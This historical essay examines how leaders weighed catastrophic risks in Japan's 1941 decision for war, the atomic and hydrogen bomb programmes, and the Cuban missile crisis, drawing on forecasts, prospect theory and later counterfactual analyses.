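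Konoe Fumimaro, the prime minister, tried to avoid war by proposing to meet President Roosevelt in person. According to Moriyama, Konoe planned to ask the Emperor, as soon as the two leaders reached a compromise, for an order that would silence the opposition at home. But the Americans were reading Japanese telegrams. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, took the offer as another example of Japanese duplicity, and the meeting never happened.

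Konoe resigned in mid-October, and General Tojo Hideki, the army minister, replaced him. The Emperor wanted the new government to reconsider the September decision from the beginning. On 1 November a liaison conference compared three courses: avoiding war and enduring hardship, deciding on war at once, and preparing for war while negotiations continued. Kaya Okinori, the finance minister, and Togo Shigenori, the foreign minister, doubted that the United States would attack if Japan held back. Nagano answered that the time for war was now and would not come later.

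The conference chose the third course, and the Imperial Conference of 5 November approved it, with negotiations to end at midnight on 30 November. On 26 November the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, sent a note calling on Japan to withdraw its forces from China and Indochina. The last Imperial Conference approved war on 1 December.

### How the oil stock set a deadline

For the November conference, planners forecast that Japan would start the war with 8.4 million kilolitres of oil, keep 1.5 million in reserve, and capture wells in the Dutch East Indies that would take time to repair. The figures below are in millions of kilolitres.

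| Year of war | Expected use | New supply | Left above the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.2 | 0.85 | 2.55 |
| Second | 5.0 | 2.6 | 0.15 |
| Third | 4.75 | 5.3 | 0.7 |

In the second year the margin was only 150,000 kilolitres, enough for eleven days of fighting. On 23 October Nagano had complained that the navy was already burning 400 tons of oil an hour, or nearly 10,000 tons a day. At that rate, about two more weeks of delay would have used up the second-year margin before the war began.

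Each week of talks made Japan's war plan less workable, so officers who thought war likely had a reason to want it soon. The United States was also building warships much faster than Japan could, which added to the pressure. If Japan waited too long, the plan could no longer work.

But the deadline applied only to starting a war, and Japan's leaders treated it as the deadline for saving the country. The size of the oil stock in December would hardly have mattered if Japan had settled with the United States and got its oil supply back. If it had neither settled nor fought, it would have faced a serious shortage, but not until after December.

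### What the forecasters found

The Total War Research Institute trained promising officials and officers and had no formal role in advising the government. In the summer of 1941, its trainees formed a mock cabinet and simulated a war with the United States. They predicted early victories, then a long struggle in which Japan would lose too many ships to supply itself, and finally Soviet intervention and defeat. They presented these findings to Konoe's cabinet in late August.

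According to the writer Inose Naoki, Tojo called the study a desk exercise, observed that Japan had not expected to beat Russia in 1904 either, and told the trainees not to discuss the study. Inose interviewed participants decades later, so Tojo's exact words are uncertain. Tojo was right that wars are full of surprises, but a surprise could have hurt Japan as easily as helped it, and he offered no estimate of his own.

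The army had meanwhile commissioned a larger study. After Japan's defeat by Soviet forces at Nomonhan in 1939, it asked Lieutenant Colonel Akimaru Jiro to set up a unit for economic warfare. He recruited leading economists, including Arisawa Hiromi, whom the police had arrested in a crackdown on left-wing academics. Their job was to measure the strength of each major economy and find its weakest point.

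According to Makino Kuniaki, *Survey of the Combined Economic War Potential of Britain and America* concluded in July 1941 that Britain could not sustain a major war alone, but that the United States could, using only about 60% of the labour it could mobilise. It also concluded that within 12 to 18 months of entering the war, the United States could cover Britain's shortages and still have $8 billion of military supplies left for other countries.

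The economists found one weak point, the ships that carried goods across the Atlantic. They estimated that sinking more than 500,000 tons of British shipping a month would make American aid useless, because Britain and America together could build little more than 6 million tons a year. They appear to have calculated that limit by adding Britain's record output, from 1920, to America's, from 1919. American yards had since adopted welding and prefabricated sections. In 1943 they alone built 12.5 million tons of merchant ships, so the estimate that gave Japan the most hope was less than half the true figure.

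Even on the economists' own figures, Japan could not itself exploit the weakness, because only Germany and Italy could sink that many ships in the Atlantic. Makino's *Conclusions of the Economic Research by the Army's Akimaru Unit* summarises the unit's report on Germany. The report predicted that German economic strength would peak in 1941, and that Germany could sustain a long war against Britain and the United States only if it beat the Soviet Union in about two months and quickly put Soviet labour and farms to use. The same report nevertheless urged Japan to seize resources in the south.

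The economists' condition for a German victory was in effect a warning indicator. On 15 November, Japan's leaders adopted a plan for ending the war that relied on Germany and Italy to help force Britain to surrender, after which the United States might agree to peace. By then Germany had been fighting the Soviet Union for nearly five months. The condition had not been met, but the plan still depended on a German victory.

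Arisawa later said that the army had burned the unit's reports because their conclusions were unwelcome. Makino shows that this is unlikely. The unit's later publications refer openly to the reports, and copies have survived, including one he found in an online second-hand book catalogue in 2014. He thinks the army saw nothing dangerous in them. Readers could conclude from them either that Japan would lose a long war or that Britain might fall if enough ships were sunk. Endo Takekatsu, one of Akimaru's superiors, recalled that the scholars had gone along with the prevailing mood by suggesting that even such a strong economy might be broken.

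The embargo changed how people read the War Ministry's own estimates, which Makino also describes. In January 1941 Colonel Okada Kikusaburo judged that Japan could probably manage a southern campaign of up to two years if it avoided war with the Soviet Union, but that a longer war with Britain and the United States would be very dangerous. In March he predicted that Japan's material strength would fall to 75–80% of its starting level in the first year of war and 65–70% in the second. Findings like these encouraged restraint, and in June the military staffs decided to expand southwards without provoking Britain and the United States. After the embargo Tojo asked for a new assessment. Okada's forecast for war had hardly changed, and he still had no confidence in Japan's position beyond two years, but this was no longer enough to stop the war because the prospect of staying at peace had got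 worse.

### Gambling to avoid a sure loss

One explanation comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. People judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, often their present situation. Most people would take $900 for certain over a 90% chance of winning $1,000, but would risk a 90% chance of losing $1,000 rather than lose $900 for certain. The average result is the same within each pair, but the second gamble has a 10% chance of losing nothing, and people tend to give small chances too much weight.

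In his 2018 book on the Akimaru unit, Makino argued that Japan saw itself as choosing between two bad options. Without war, the embargo would steadily exhaust the country. War would very probably end in a terrible defeat, but Japan had a small chance of escaping that if Germany won and the Americans lost heart. People who see their choice this way may prefer the gamble even when it is worse on average. The forecasts could therefore make war more attractive, because they made decline under the embargo seem certain.

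*A Cross-Cultural Exploration of the Reference Dependence of Crucial Group Decisions* (Levi and Whyte, 1997) had already analysed the conference transcripts and found them consistent with prospect theory. Kobayashi accepts the general approach but objects that the paper treats rival institutions as one decision-maker and covers only the last months, when a close-knit group under stress might have persuaded itself to go to war for other reasons. He studies the army instead, and treats full withdrawal from China as the sure loss.

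A rough calculation supports his emphasis on how the army saw withdrawal. Take Nagano's 30% literally and assume that victory would cost nothing. Call the loss from withdrawal L and the loss from defeat D. Someone who minimises the average loss fights only if:

0.7 × D < L, so D must be less than about 1.4 × L

In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated that people feel a loss of size x in proportion to x^0.88, and that they treat a 70% chance of loss as if it were about 59%. The condition becomes:

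0.59 × D^0.88 < L^0.88, so D must be less than about 1.8 × L

Prospect theory's best-known finding, that a loss hurts about twice as much as an equal gain pleases, makes no difference here because withdrawal from China and defeat are both losses. The theory does make gambling on war more tempting, but only for someone who already thinks withdrawal is more than half as bad as losing to the United States. If the chance of success was only 10%, withdrawal had to seem about three-quarters as bad as defeat for war to look like the better choice. Most of the explanation therefore lies in why leaving China seemed so terrible.

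Kobayashi traces the army's refusal to withdraw from China to its history there. Each disappointment had led the army to commit more, first to make Manchuria profitable and then to protect what it held. Withdrawal would have meant admitting that the effort had failed and accepting an international order, led by Britain and the United States, that many officers found humiliating. On 5 November, Tojo said that Japan had already sent a million men abroad, left more than 100,000 people dead, wounded or bereaved, endured four years of hardship and spent tens of billions of yen. He argued that these sacrifices had to produce results, but fighting the United States could not undo any of the losses.

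Other scholars rely less on psychology. *The Pacific War*, a Waseda University study, treats the attack as a preventive war, in which a declining state fights before its position gets worse. This explanation fits the timing very well, and Nagano made much the same argument. But it does not explain why leaders who feared decline would not stop it by giving up China, unless they believed that the United States would then demand more.

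Hatashin (2012) argues that the leaders did not really want war but failed for organisational reasons to stop the movement towards it. Eri Hotta's *Japan 1941*, which Kingston reviews in *A High-Stakes Gamble*, argues that responsibility was so spread out that nobody felt it. Moriyama describes policies written to contain both sides of an argument so that no one would object. Unlike prospect theory, these accounts explain how a country could fight a war that several of its ministers doubted. Kaya and Togo faced the same bleak forecasts as Nagano but leaned towards waiting, so a general human taste for gambling cannot be the whole explanation.

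The explanations are partly compatible. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Risk Choice and Democracy* (Tsuneki, 2019) notes that Makino's book itself connects Japan's risky choice with its divided leadership. The army's refusal to accept a loss probably mattered so much because the constitution gave no one else an easy way to overrule it.

### The option that leaders refused

Withdrawal from China was the obvious alternative to war, but the liaison conference did not include it among the three courses it compared on 1 November. Japan's negotiators could offer a partial withdrawal, with troops staying in parts of China for about 25 years. The army had once considered going further. In 1938 its General Staff planned to reduce its forces in China if the war there was not over by 1940, but gave way when commanders in the field objected.

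Konoe discussed withdrawal with his senior ministers on 12 October. According to a summary by JACAR, a Japanese historical archive, the navy opposed withdrawal, but Kobayashi's evidence suggests that the army was the main obstacle. Two days later Tojo told the cabinet that withdrawal was the central issue.

Leaving China would have had serious drawbacks. Hull's note did not make clear whether Japan also had to leave Manchuria, which would have been a far larger concession, but Kobayashi follows Tojo in reading it as including Manchuria. Some officers had attempted a coup in 1936, and officers might have tried again if the government had ordered a retreat. Japan also could not be sure that the Americans would restore trade and ask for nothing more, although Hull's note offered to unfreeze Japanese assets and negotiate a trade agreement.

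These risks are serious, but they are not the same as national ruin. Kobayashi points out that losing to the United States would force Japan out of China anyway, and add the damage of the war. If catastrophe means the destruction of the country, withdrawing from China was probably much safer for Japan as a whole than going to war. But withdrawal was itself a catastrophe if the word means the loss of the army's position in China, and in that sense Japan had no acceptable option. The leaders treated that loss as the destruction of the country when they called their demands the minimum for self-preservation.

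Konoe could not order a withdrawal while the army minister refused it, so a safer course for Japan was politically unavailable to him. He tried to change that by proposing a meeting with Roosevelt, but the attempt failed, partly because the Americans, who could have made retreat easier for him, did not trust him.

The remaining alternative was to endure the embargo. This was dangerous, since Japan would have grown weaker while the United States rearmed, but it would have given Japan time to see whether Germany could beat the Soviet Union. On 29 November the former prime minister Yonai Mitsumasa warned the government not to lose everything at once in trying to avoid a gradual decline.

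Japan surrendered in August 1945, after about three million of its people had died, and lost China, Manchuria and the rest of its empire. Captured oil at first arrived faster than the planners had expected, but Allied forces then sank the tankers, much as the institute's trainees had feared. The leaders had been right about the danger of war, but their belief that Japan could not survive without its position in China looks much weaker. Japan later became rich without an empire, though it had American protection and access to foreign markets that nobody could have counted on in 1941.

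## The atomic and hydrogen bomb decisions, 1939 to 1950

On 9 October 1941, President Roosevelt approved a programme to build an atomic bomb. Many of the scientists who had asked for it hated the idea of such a weapon, but they thought holding back would be worse because they feared that Germany would get one first. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, other Americans made much the same argument for the hydrogen bomb, which they also knew was dangerous.

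### Racing a rival that had stopped

The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret. He saw at once that Germany might use Hahn's discovery to build a bomb, and in August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to warn President Roosevelt.

In Britain, the refugee physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote the memorandum that started the country's bomb programme. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) quotes their argument that no shelter would protect people from a German bomb, so the best reply was "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". They thought Britain should begin at once, even if it never meant to attack with one. Frisch later added that the idea was fairly obvious, so some German had probably had it too.

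Szilard also tried to slow Germany down by keeping research out of the journals. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie published his chain-reaction results anyway, but Enrico Fermi agreed to withhold his measurements of graphite, a material usable in reactors. Ord thinks this probably left the Germans dependent on heavy water, which was scarce and easier for the Allies to attack. If so, a little secrecy reduced the inaction risk with almost no downside, though nobody could have relied on it alone.

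The fear of Germany was reasonable. HistoryNet points out that the Germans had begun uranium research two years before the Americans and quickly rebuilt a heavy-water plant in Norway after an Allied raid. Ord adds that Germany spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the bomb, so it could have afforded a large programme. Its main weakness was a shortage of outstanding physicists, many of whom the Nazis had driven abroad.

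But Germany gave up its effort to build a bomb early. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken arms races, dates the decision to June 1942. Armaments minister Albert Speer and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the labour and materials. The Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* puts the decision somewhat later, by the end of 1942. Whichever date is right, the United States spent most of its money on the bomb after Germany had given up.

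General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, set up the Alsos mission to follow the Allied armies through Europe and find out how far the Germans had got towards an atomic bomb. In November 1944 its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, went through papers that German physicists had left in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb. The Americans kept working, tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August.

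### Why nobody had planned to check

Groves had an organisation investigating the German bomb, but nobody had decided what the Americans should do if there wasn't one. Many scientists had joined because of Germany, but Groves controlled the intelligence. In a comment on a post by the historian Alex Wellerstein, Groves's biographer Stan Norris wrote that Groves accepted around the beginning of December 1944 that there was no German bomb, and tried to limit the news so that the scientists would keep working.

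Officials also had other uses for the bomb by then. Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed it. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat left on Christmas Eve that year. He recalled that the colleagues who stayed most often said they were curious to see whether their calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work.

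Rotblat's departure has become famous as an act of conscience, but according to his biographer, Andrew Brown, the British also partly pushed him out (Wellerstein 2012, *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*). They were in a dispute with Groves over French scientists and wanted to remove everyone who wasn't British from their team. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish nationality, and his wife was trapped in Poland. Norris adds that Rotblat stayed for about eight months after the dinner with Groves. That delay fits Rotblat's explanation that his concern was the German bomb, because he said he asked to leave within days of hearing that Germany had abandoned it.

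He also had evidence about Germany's progress that didn't depend on spies. As soon as he reached Los Alamos, early in 1944, he could see how enormous the American effort was and how far it still had to go. Germany, under heavy attack, was unlikely to be doing better. He stayed because the Germans might have found a shortcut. The American project could have turned this reasoning into a warning indicator by listing the factories and materials a German bomb would need, and agreeing to review the whole project if Allied intelligence couldn't find them by a certain date.

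A review might well have changed nothing, since the war with Japan was still going on. But the government would have had to state its new reasons, at least to those who knew the secret, and weigh them against the danger of an arms race with the Soviet Union. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had proposed reducing that danger by bringing the Soviets in as partners. Roosevelt was interested, but Churchill blocked the plan. Ord observes that the plan would have given away little, because Soviet spies were already stealing the secrets.

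Ord considers the race against Germany a reasonable choice given what people knew at the time. *Are you really in a race?* emphasises the harm done by the mistake, which may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. That estimate rests on a guess about what a peacetime Congress would have funded. The two judgements are compatible, because a decision that was reasonable in 1941 still needed checking in 1943. Einstein said after the war that if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb, "I would have done nothing".

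### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942 a small group of physicists at Berkeley was studying whether an atomic explosion could ignite a much larger fusion bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether such an explosion might also ignite the air. Two nitrogen nuclei can react and release energy. If that energy made the surrounding air hot enough for more nitrogen to react, the reaction could spread around the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct Los Alamos, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton.

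Stopping the American project would not have removed this danger because, as Ord notes, a German test could also have ignited the atmosphere. *Are you really in a race?* reports that Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German programme, could not rule this out either. In both countries, scientists could at least calculate the risk before anyone tested a bomb.

Hans Bethe, another member of the Berkeley group, did the first calculation and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", as he told the journalist John Horgan (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, 2015). Emil Konopinski later did a more careful calculation at Los Alamos. In 1946 Konopinski, Teller and a colleague wrote up the argument in report LA-602.

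The three physicists compared how quickly nitrogen reactions heat the air with how quickly fast-moving electrons cool it by giving off radiation, most of which escapes because air is transparent. The fire can spread only if the heating exceeds the cooling. Where they were uncertain, the physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They still concluded that the losses "always overcompensate the gains", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

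At a little over 100 billion degrees, the margin was uncomfortably small, with losses only about 1.6 times the gains. But heating enough air to that temperature would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, and even then the radiation would draw extra energy from the electrons and stop the reaction. According to Bethe (1946), the air around a real bomb reached only about a million degrees, roughly one-twentieth of the temperature at the centre of the Sun. He called the margin of safety enormous but insisted that scientists repeat the check for every new kind of bomb. LA-602 also ends cautiously, noting that the argument was complicated, the experimental evidence was thin, and more work was highly desirable.

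The story that Compton set a limit on the risk comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959. In the usual version, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly lower. Horgan gives the limit as one in three million, which is nine times stricter. Bethe wrote in the 1970s that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been no chance at all.

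Bethe's objection is convincing, because the calculation shows that the air loses energy faster than it gains it and doesn't produce a probability. A figure of three in a million could only describe how much Compton trusted the physicists, and so much trust would have been hard to justify. Bethe told Horgan that in 1942 the same group thought liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, might be very easy to ignite with an atomic bomb. It turned out to be very difficult.

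Buck also quotes Compton as saying that it would be "[b]etter to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run a chance of ending humanity. Taken literally, that rules out any risk, including three in a million. A three-in-a-million chance of killing all of the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 amounts to about 7,000 deaths on average, far fewer than in many weeks of the war, though this ignores everyone who would never have been born. The three-in-a-million limit is the best-known example of one chosen in advance, but it may never have been set.

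### The argument over the Super

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. Most officials were shocked, although Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the American weapons laboratories, recalls in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that most atomic scientists had expected a Soviet bomb to take four or five years.

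The Atomic Energy Commission ran the American nuclear programme. On 5 October one of its members, Lewis Strauss, urged in a memo an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. Time's *A Matter of Energy* describes the memo. The bomb would use an atomic explosion to ignite a large quantity of deuterium. The commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, and eight of the nine met at the end of October.

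The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought that a determined effort to build the Super had "a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years". Once the designers had solved the problem of ignition, they could make the bomb as large as they liked by adding more deuterium. Theory could never settle whether a design would work, so they would have to explode one to find out.

All eight opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, but they wanted to strengthen the rest of the arsenal. They wanted the United States to produce more uranium and plutonium, develop atomic weapons for the battlefield, and go ahead with tests of "boosting", in which a small amount of fusion makes an atomic bomb more efficient.

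Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the chemist James Conant, signed a statement that the United States should never build the Super, because it might become a weapon of genocide. They doubted that the Soviets would have one within ten years, and they argued that if the Soviets built and used one, the large American stock of atomic bombs would allow an equally effective reply. They hoped that American restraint would set an example. Yet they also wrote that nobody should demonstrate the bomb until world opinion changed, which sounds more like a postponement. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* records that when a lawyer questioned Oppenheimer about this in 1954, he first denied that their opposition had been permanent, then admitted that they had written "never".

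Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi signed a separate statement. They called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they tied an American promise not to develop it to an invitation for other countries to promise the same. They thought the United States could probably detect a test even without inspectors. This made their proposal close to a verified agreement, because nobody could be sure a design worked without exploding it, and a country that cheated would have to reveal itself at that important stage. The United States would also still have its atomic bombs.

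Teller had pressed for the Super for years. In 1945 he told Fermi that if the Super was possible, American scientists could only delay it, and that countries would negotiate better once they knew how bad the danger was. In York's summary, advocates argued in 1949 that the Soviets would succeed sooner or later, so giving up the Super would make the United States a second-class power at best and might amount to surrender. Strauss told President Truman that a government of atheists was unlikely to hold back on moral grounds.

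The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, thought it would be intolerable if the Soviet Union had the Super and the United States did not. They also warned that other countries might see a public promise not to build it as the first step towards giving up all atomic weapons, and might change sides. These concerns were about how allies and enemies would react, which the committee could not determine by comparing bombs.

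The members of the Atomic Energy Commission were divided over the hydrogen bomb. In a memorandum published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, they acknowledged that the final decision lay outside the commission. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, wanted to announce restraint and reopen talks on international control. On 31 January 1950, Truman ordered work on the bomb to continue. By one well-known account, he asked his advisers whether the Russians could build it, and when they said yes, he said the United States had no choice.

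The advisers had given Truman at least two other choices, and neither depended on the Russians being unable to build a hydrogen bomb. No one yet knew how to make the weapon work, either. In August 1950, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* reported that it was still impossible to say whether any such bomb was feasible. In 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found the design that solved the problem.

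### What waiting would have cost

York checked the claim that restraint was unsafe by working out what would probably have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice. He started from the nuclear tests that actually took place.

| Test | Date | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Mike, the first American superbomb | 1 November 1952 | 10 megatons |
| King, a large American fission bomb | November 1952 | 500 kilotons |
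| Joe 4, a Soviet bomb that used some fusion | 12 August 1953 | A few hundred kilotons |
| Bravo, an American superbomb that aircraft could carry with few changes | 1 March 1954 | 15 megatons |
| The first Soviet superbomb | November 1955 | A few megatons |

Many people thought the race had been close because the Soviets tested Joe 4 only nine months after Mike. But Joe 4 used a large amount of ordinary bomb material to burn a small amount of fusion fuel, and its yield was probably below King's. The Soviets did not test a bomb comparable to Mike until three years after Mike.

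York then assumed that the United States had held back and the Soviets had not. King would still have been ready by November 1952, so Joe 4 would not have given the Soviets an advantage. But it would have alarmed the Americans into starting a crash programme in August 1953. If that programme had taken as long as the real one, it would have produced a superbomb by April 1956. York thought it might have finished as early as September 1955, because the designers would have had better computers and the results of the boosting tests.

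| | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

The Soviet date is later in the probable case because the Soviets would have had no Mike test to show them that a better design existed. There is some evidence that Mike influenced the Soviet project. A month after the test, Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the project, told its leaders to make every effort to finish the bomb that became Joe 4, though they were already building it. The AIP's *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design* describes how the physicist Andrei Sakharov joined a Soviet hydrogen bomb study in June 1948, well before the American debate.

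In the worst case, the United States would have given up a three-year lead and fallen about five months behind. York did not think five months would have mattered, because a country needs years to turn one successful test into a large stock of weapons. By later estimates, the United States had about 300 atomic bombs at the end of 1950 and the Soviet Union had about five.

The committee's claim that atomic bombs could provide an equally effective reply also holds up fairly well. The area a bomb destroys grows more slowly than its energy:

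area ∝ yield^(2/3)

This is why the six signatories expected a bomb with 100 to 1,000 times the energy to destroy only about 20 to 100 times the area. By the same rule, Mike would have destroyed about seven times the area that King would, so seven or eight Kings could have done similar damage. Those bombs would have needed more aircraft and far more of the scarce uranium, but they would have been a formidable deterrent.

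York relied on dates that nobody could have known in January 1950. He also considered the military balance rather than the loss of confidence among allies that worried the Joint Chiefs. Still, his worst case is much milder than surrender, and the main protection in it, the stock of atomic bombs, already existed when Truman decided.

Sakharov gave the best-known argument against the committee in his memoirs, published in 1990. He wrote that Stalin and Beria already understood what the hydrogen bomb could do and that nothing would have stopped them. He thought they would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and tried to take advantage of it. Sakharov knew the Soviet project from the inside, though not Stalin's private thinking, and his judgement makes it very doubtful that an American example would have changed Soviet policy in 1950.

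Sakharov's view weakens York's argument much less, because both of York's alternatives assume that the Soviets would go ahead. It mainly weakens York's hope that a delay might have lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power and could agree to limit the weapon. York gave that much less than an even chance, but thought the possible agreement was worth a small risk. Stalin died in March 1953, so Sakharov's description of him does not show what his successors would have done. In the game model of racing, too, pausing alone is easier to justify when the winner gains less, and the American stockpile limited what the Soviets could have gained by getting the hydrogen bomb first.

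Fermi and Rabi's proposal also offered a warning indicator, which the wartime project had lacked. Under it, a president could have treated any Soviet test involving fusion as the signal to resume work. That signal would have come with Joe 4, 27 months before the first Soviet superbomb. At the pace of the real American programme, the United States would have needed about five months longer than that to develop its own superbomb, so the plan's safety depended on the atomic stockpile in the meantime.

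## The Cuban missile crisis of 1962

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in western Cuba. President Kennedy had publicly warned the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, not to put offensive missiles in Cuba. Truman's advisers had argued about a weapon that would take years to build, but Kennedy's had only days before the missiles were ready. They met in secret from 16 October, as the group later known as the ExComm, and found that almost every option they considered carried a risk of war.

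### The options and their dangers

How the advisers divided the work on the first day shaped the list of options. According to the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, the Pentagon was to study a quick air strike, possibly followed by an invasion, while the State Department studied how to act without losing the support of allies. The next day the CIA's director, John McCone, listed three main courses in a memorandum in the State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath*. The United States could do nothing, impose an all-out blockade, or attack on one of four scales. He included warnings to Khrushchev and appeals to the United Nations only as steps to take before using force.

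The United States had respectable reasons to do nothing. McCone recorded the point that Western Europe and Turkey had lived under Soviet medium-range missiles for years. The Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* reports that Kennedy, his defense secretary Robert McNamara and his national security adviser McGeorge Bundy saw little added military threat, but they worried about how others would interpret American inaction. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, thought inaction would free the Soviets to act wherever they wished. Kennedy feared that allies would lose confidence in the United States, though he also expected them to oppose an attack on Cuba.

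Charles Bohlen, a diplomat and Soviet specialist, wanted to write to Khrushchev before choosing any military action. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, objected that the United States would get stuck in talks.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an air strike of 800 sorties. McNamara told the National Security Council on 20 October that the strike would destroy two-thirds of the missiles at best, and that the Soviets could fire the rest. Sixteen missiles were operational by then, so at least five would have survived. He expected the strike to kill several thousand Russians and probably lead to an invasion. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, answered that leaving the missiles in place was more dangerous than attacking them, and that the Soviets would soon hide them too well to find. Kennedy worried most about Berlin. According to the History News Network, he told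 the Chiefs on 19 October that attacking Cuba would give the Soviets "a clear line to take Berlin".

An invasion was the surest way to remove the missiles, but it would have meant fighting Soviet troops. McNamara estimated that there were 6,000 to 8,000 of them, but there were almost 43,000.

A blockade could not remove missiles that had already arrived. Kennedy pointed out that about fifty might be operational by mid-December, and he thought the Soviets might blockade Berlin in response. McCone and Dillon feared that the Cubans would launch missiles while the United States waited.

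### Why the blockade won

In a memorandum of 18 October, Kennedy's special counsel, Theodore Sorensen, listed McNamara and Taylor as supporters of a large air strike and Rusk as a supporter of a small one. Two days later McNamara was leading the argument for a blockade, and Rusk had joined him. In *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1982), Rusk, McNamara and colleagues wrote that a quick decision could have carried a much higher risk of catastrophe. They were defending their own conduct, but Sorensen's list supports their claim, since a decision on 18 October might well have been for a strike.

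The JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962) show a more careful comparison than Japan's leaders made in 1941. McNamara listed three disadvantages of the blockade: it would be slow, cause political trouble at home and perhaps make the United States look weak. He also listed four advantages, including that it avoided a sudden attack that might escalate to general war. Attorney General Robert Kennedy proposed starting with a blockade and bombing the missile sites only if the Soviets kept building.

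Starting with a blockade kept the air strike available for later, whereas a strike could not be undone. Waiting meant that more missiles would be ready if the bombers did go, but it also gave Khrushchev time to reconsider and Kennedy time to learn more. Kennedy said that if the blockade began on Sunday, they would know by Monday or Tuesday whether work on the missiles had stopped. He announced the blockade on Monday 22 October, calling it a quarantine.

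Work on the missile sites continued, and by 27 October the Soviet missile division could fire from all 24 of its launchers. This was close to a warning indicator, and it pointed towards an air strike, but Kennedy did not order one. An indicator can correctly show that one option is failing without showing that the next option is any safer.

### What the odds were worth

Several participants later put a number on the danger.

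| Person | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | Between one in three and even | War with the Soviet Union |
| McNamara | One in 50 | Nuclear war |
| Bundy | One in 100 | Nuclear war |
| Dillon | About zero | Nuclear war |

*Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) traces Kennedy's figure to Sorensen's 1965 book and gives it as the odds of war, not specifically nuclear war. Later writers often dropped the distinction. The Harvard Gazette (2007) made this one remembered remark look like a scholarly finding by crediting the odds to historians and attaching an estimate of 100 million deaths.

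The lower figures are no better supported. McNamara and Dillon gave theirs at a meeting in 1987, 25 years after the crisis. Nye, who was there, adds in *The Cuban missile crisis at 50* (2012) that McNamara rated the danger much higher after learning in the 1990s that nuclear weapons had already reached Cuba. None of these estimates comes with a calculation. Hellman warns that the participants sometimes had reasons to exaggerate the risk and sometimes to play it down.

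The peaceful outcome does little to settle who was right. Suppose someone began by thinking that a risk of one in two and a risk of one in 100 were equally plausible. After the crisis ended without war, the probability of the lower figure would be:

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.50) = 66%

That is only a modest change from 50%. All four figures describe the crisis as a whole, so Kennedy could not have used them to judge whether a strike was more dangerous than a blockade. They reflected how far each man was willing to go. Dillon, who saw almost no chance of nuclear war, would have pushed the Soviets harder than McNamara would. Bundy drew a more cautious lesson from a low number. Thomas Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, quotes him as saying that even a very small risk could be "much too large for comfort".

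### What nobody in Washington knew

On 20 October McCone admitted that the United States did not know whether any nuclear warheads had reached Cuba. George Ball, the under secretary of state, thought a blockade might prove that none had, in which case the missiles would be useless. The first warheads had already arrived on 4 October.

The National Security Archive (2013) counts 36 warheads for the medium-range missiles and another 98 for tactical, or short-range battlefield, weapons. Eighty of the tactical warheads were for cruise missiles, 12 were for Luna rockets and six were aircraft bombs. American analysts saw a Luna launcher in photographs as early as 25 October but discounted the possibility that it had nuclear warheads. They mistook the cruise missiles for conventional coastal defences.

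It is uncertain whether Soviet commanders would have used these weapons. A draft order from September would have let them fire if the Americans attacked and they could not reach Moscow, but the defence minister never signed it. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment, said that commanders had received the same authority orally. On 27 October Moscow forbade them to use tactical nuclear weapons without its order. The National Security Archive concludes that the commanders would almost certainly have used the weapons in the first salvo against a landing, which sounds too confident given the ban. But they had the physical means to fire, and an invasion could easily have cut their link to Moscow.

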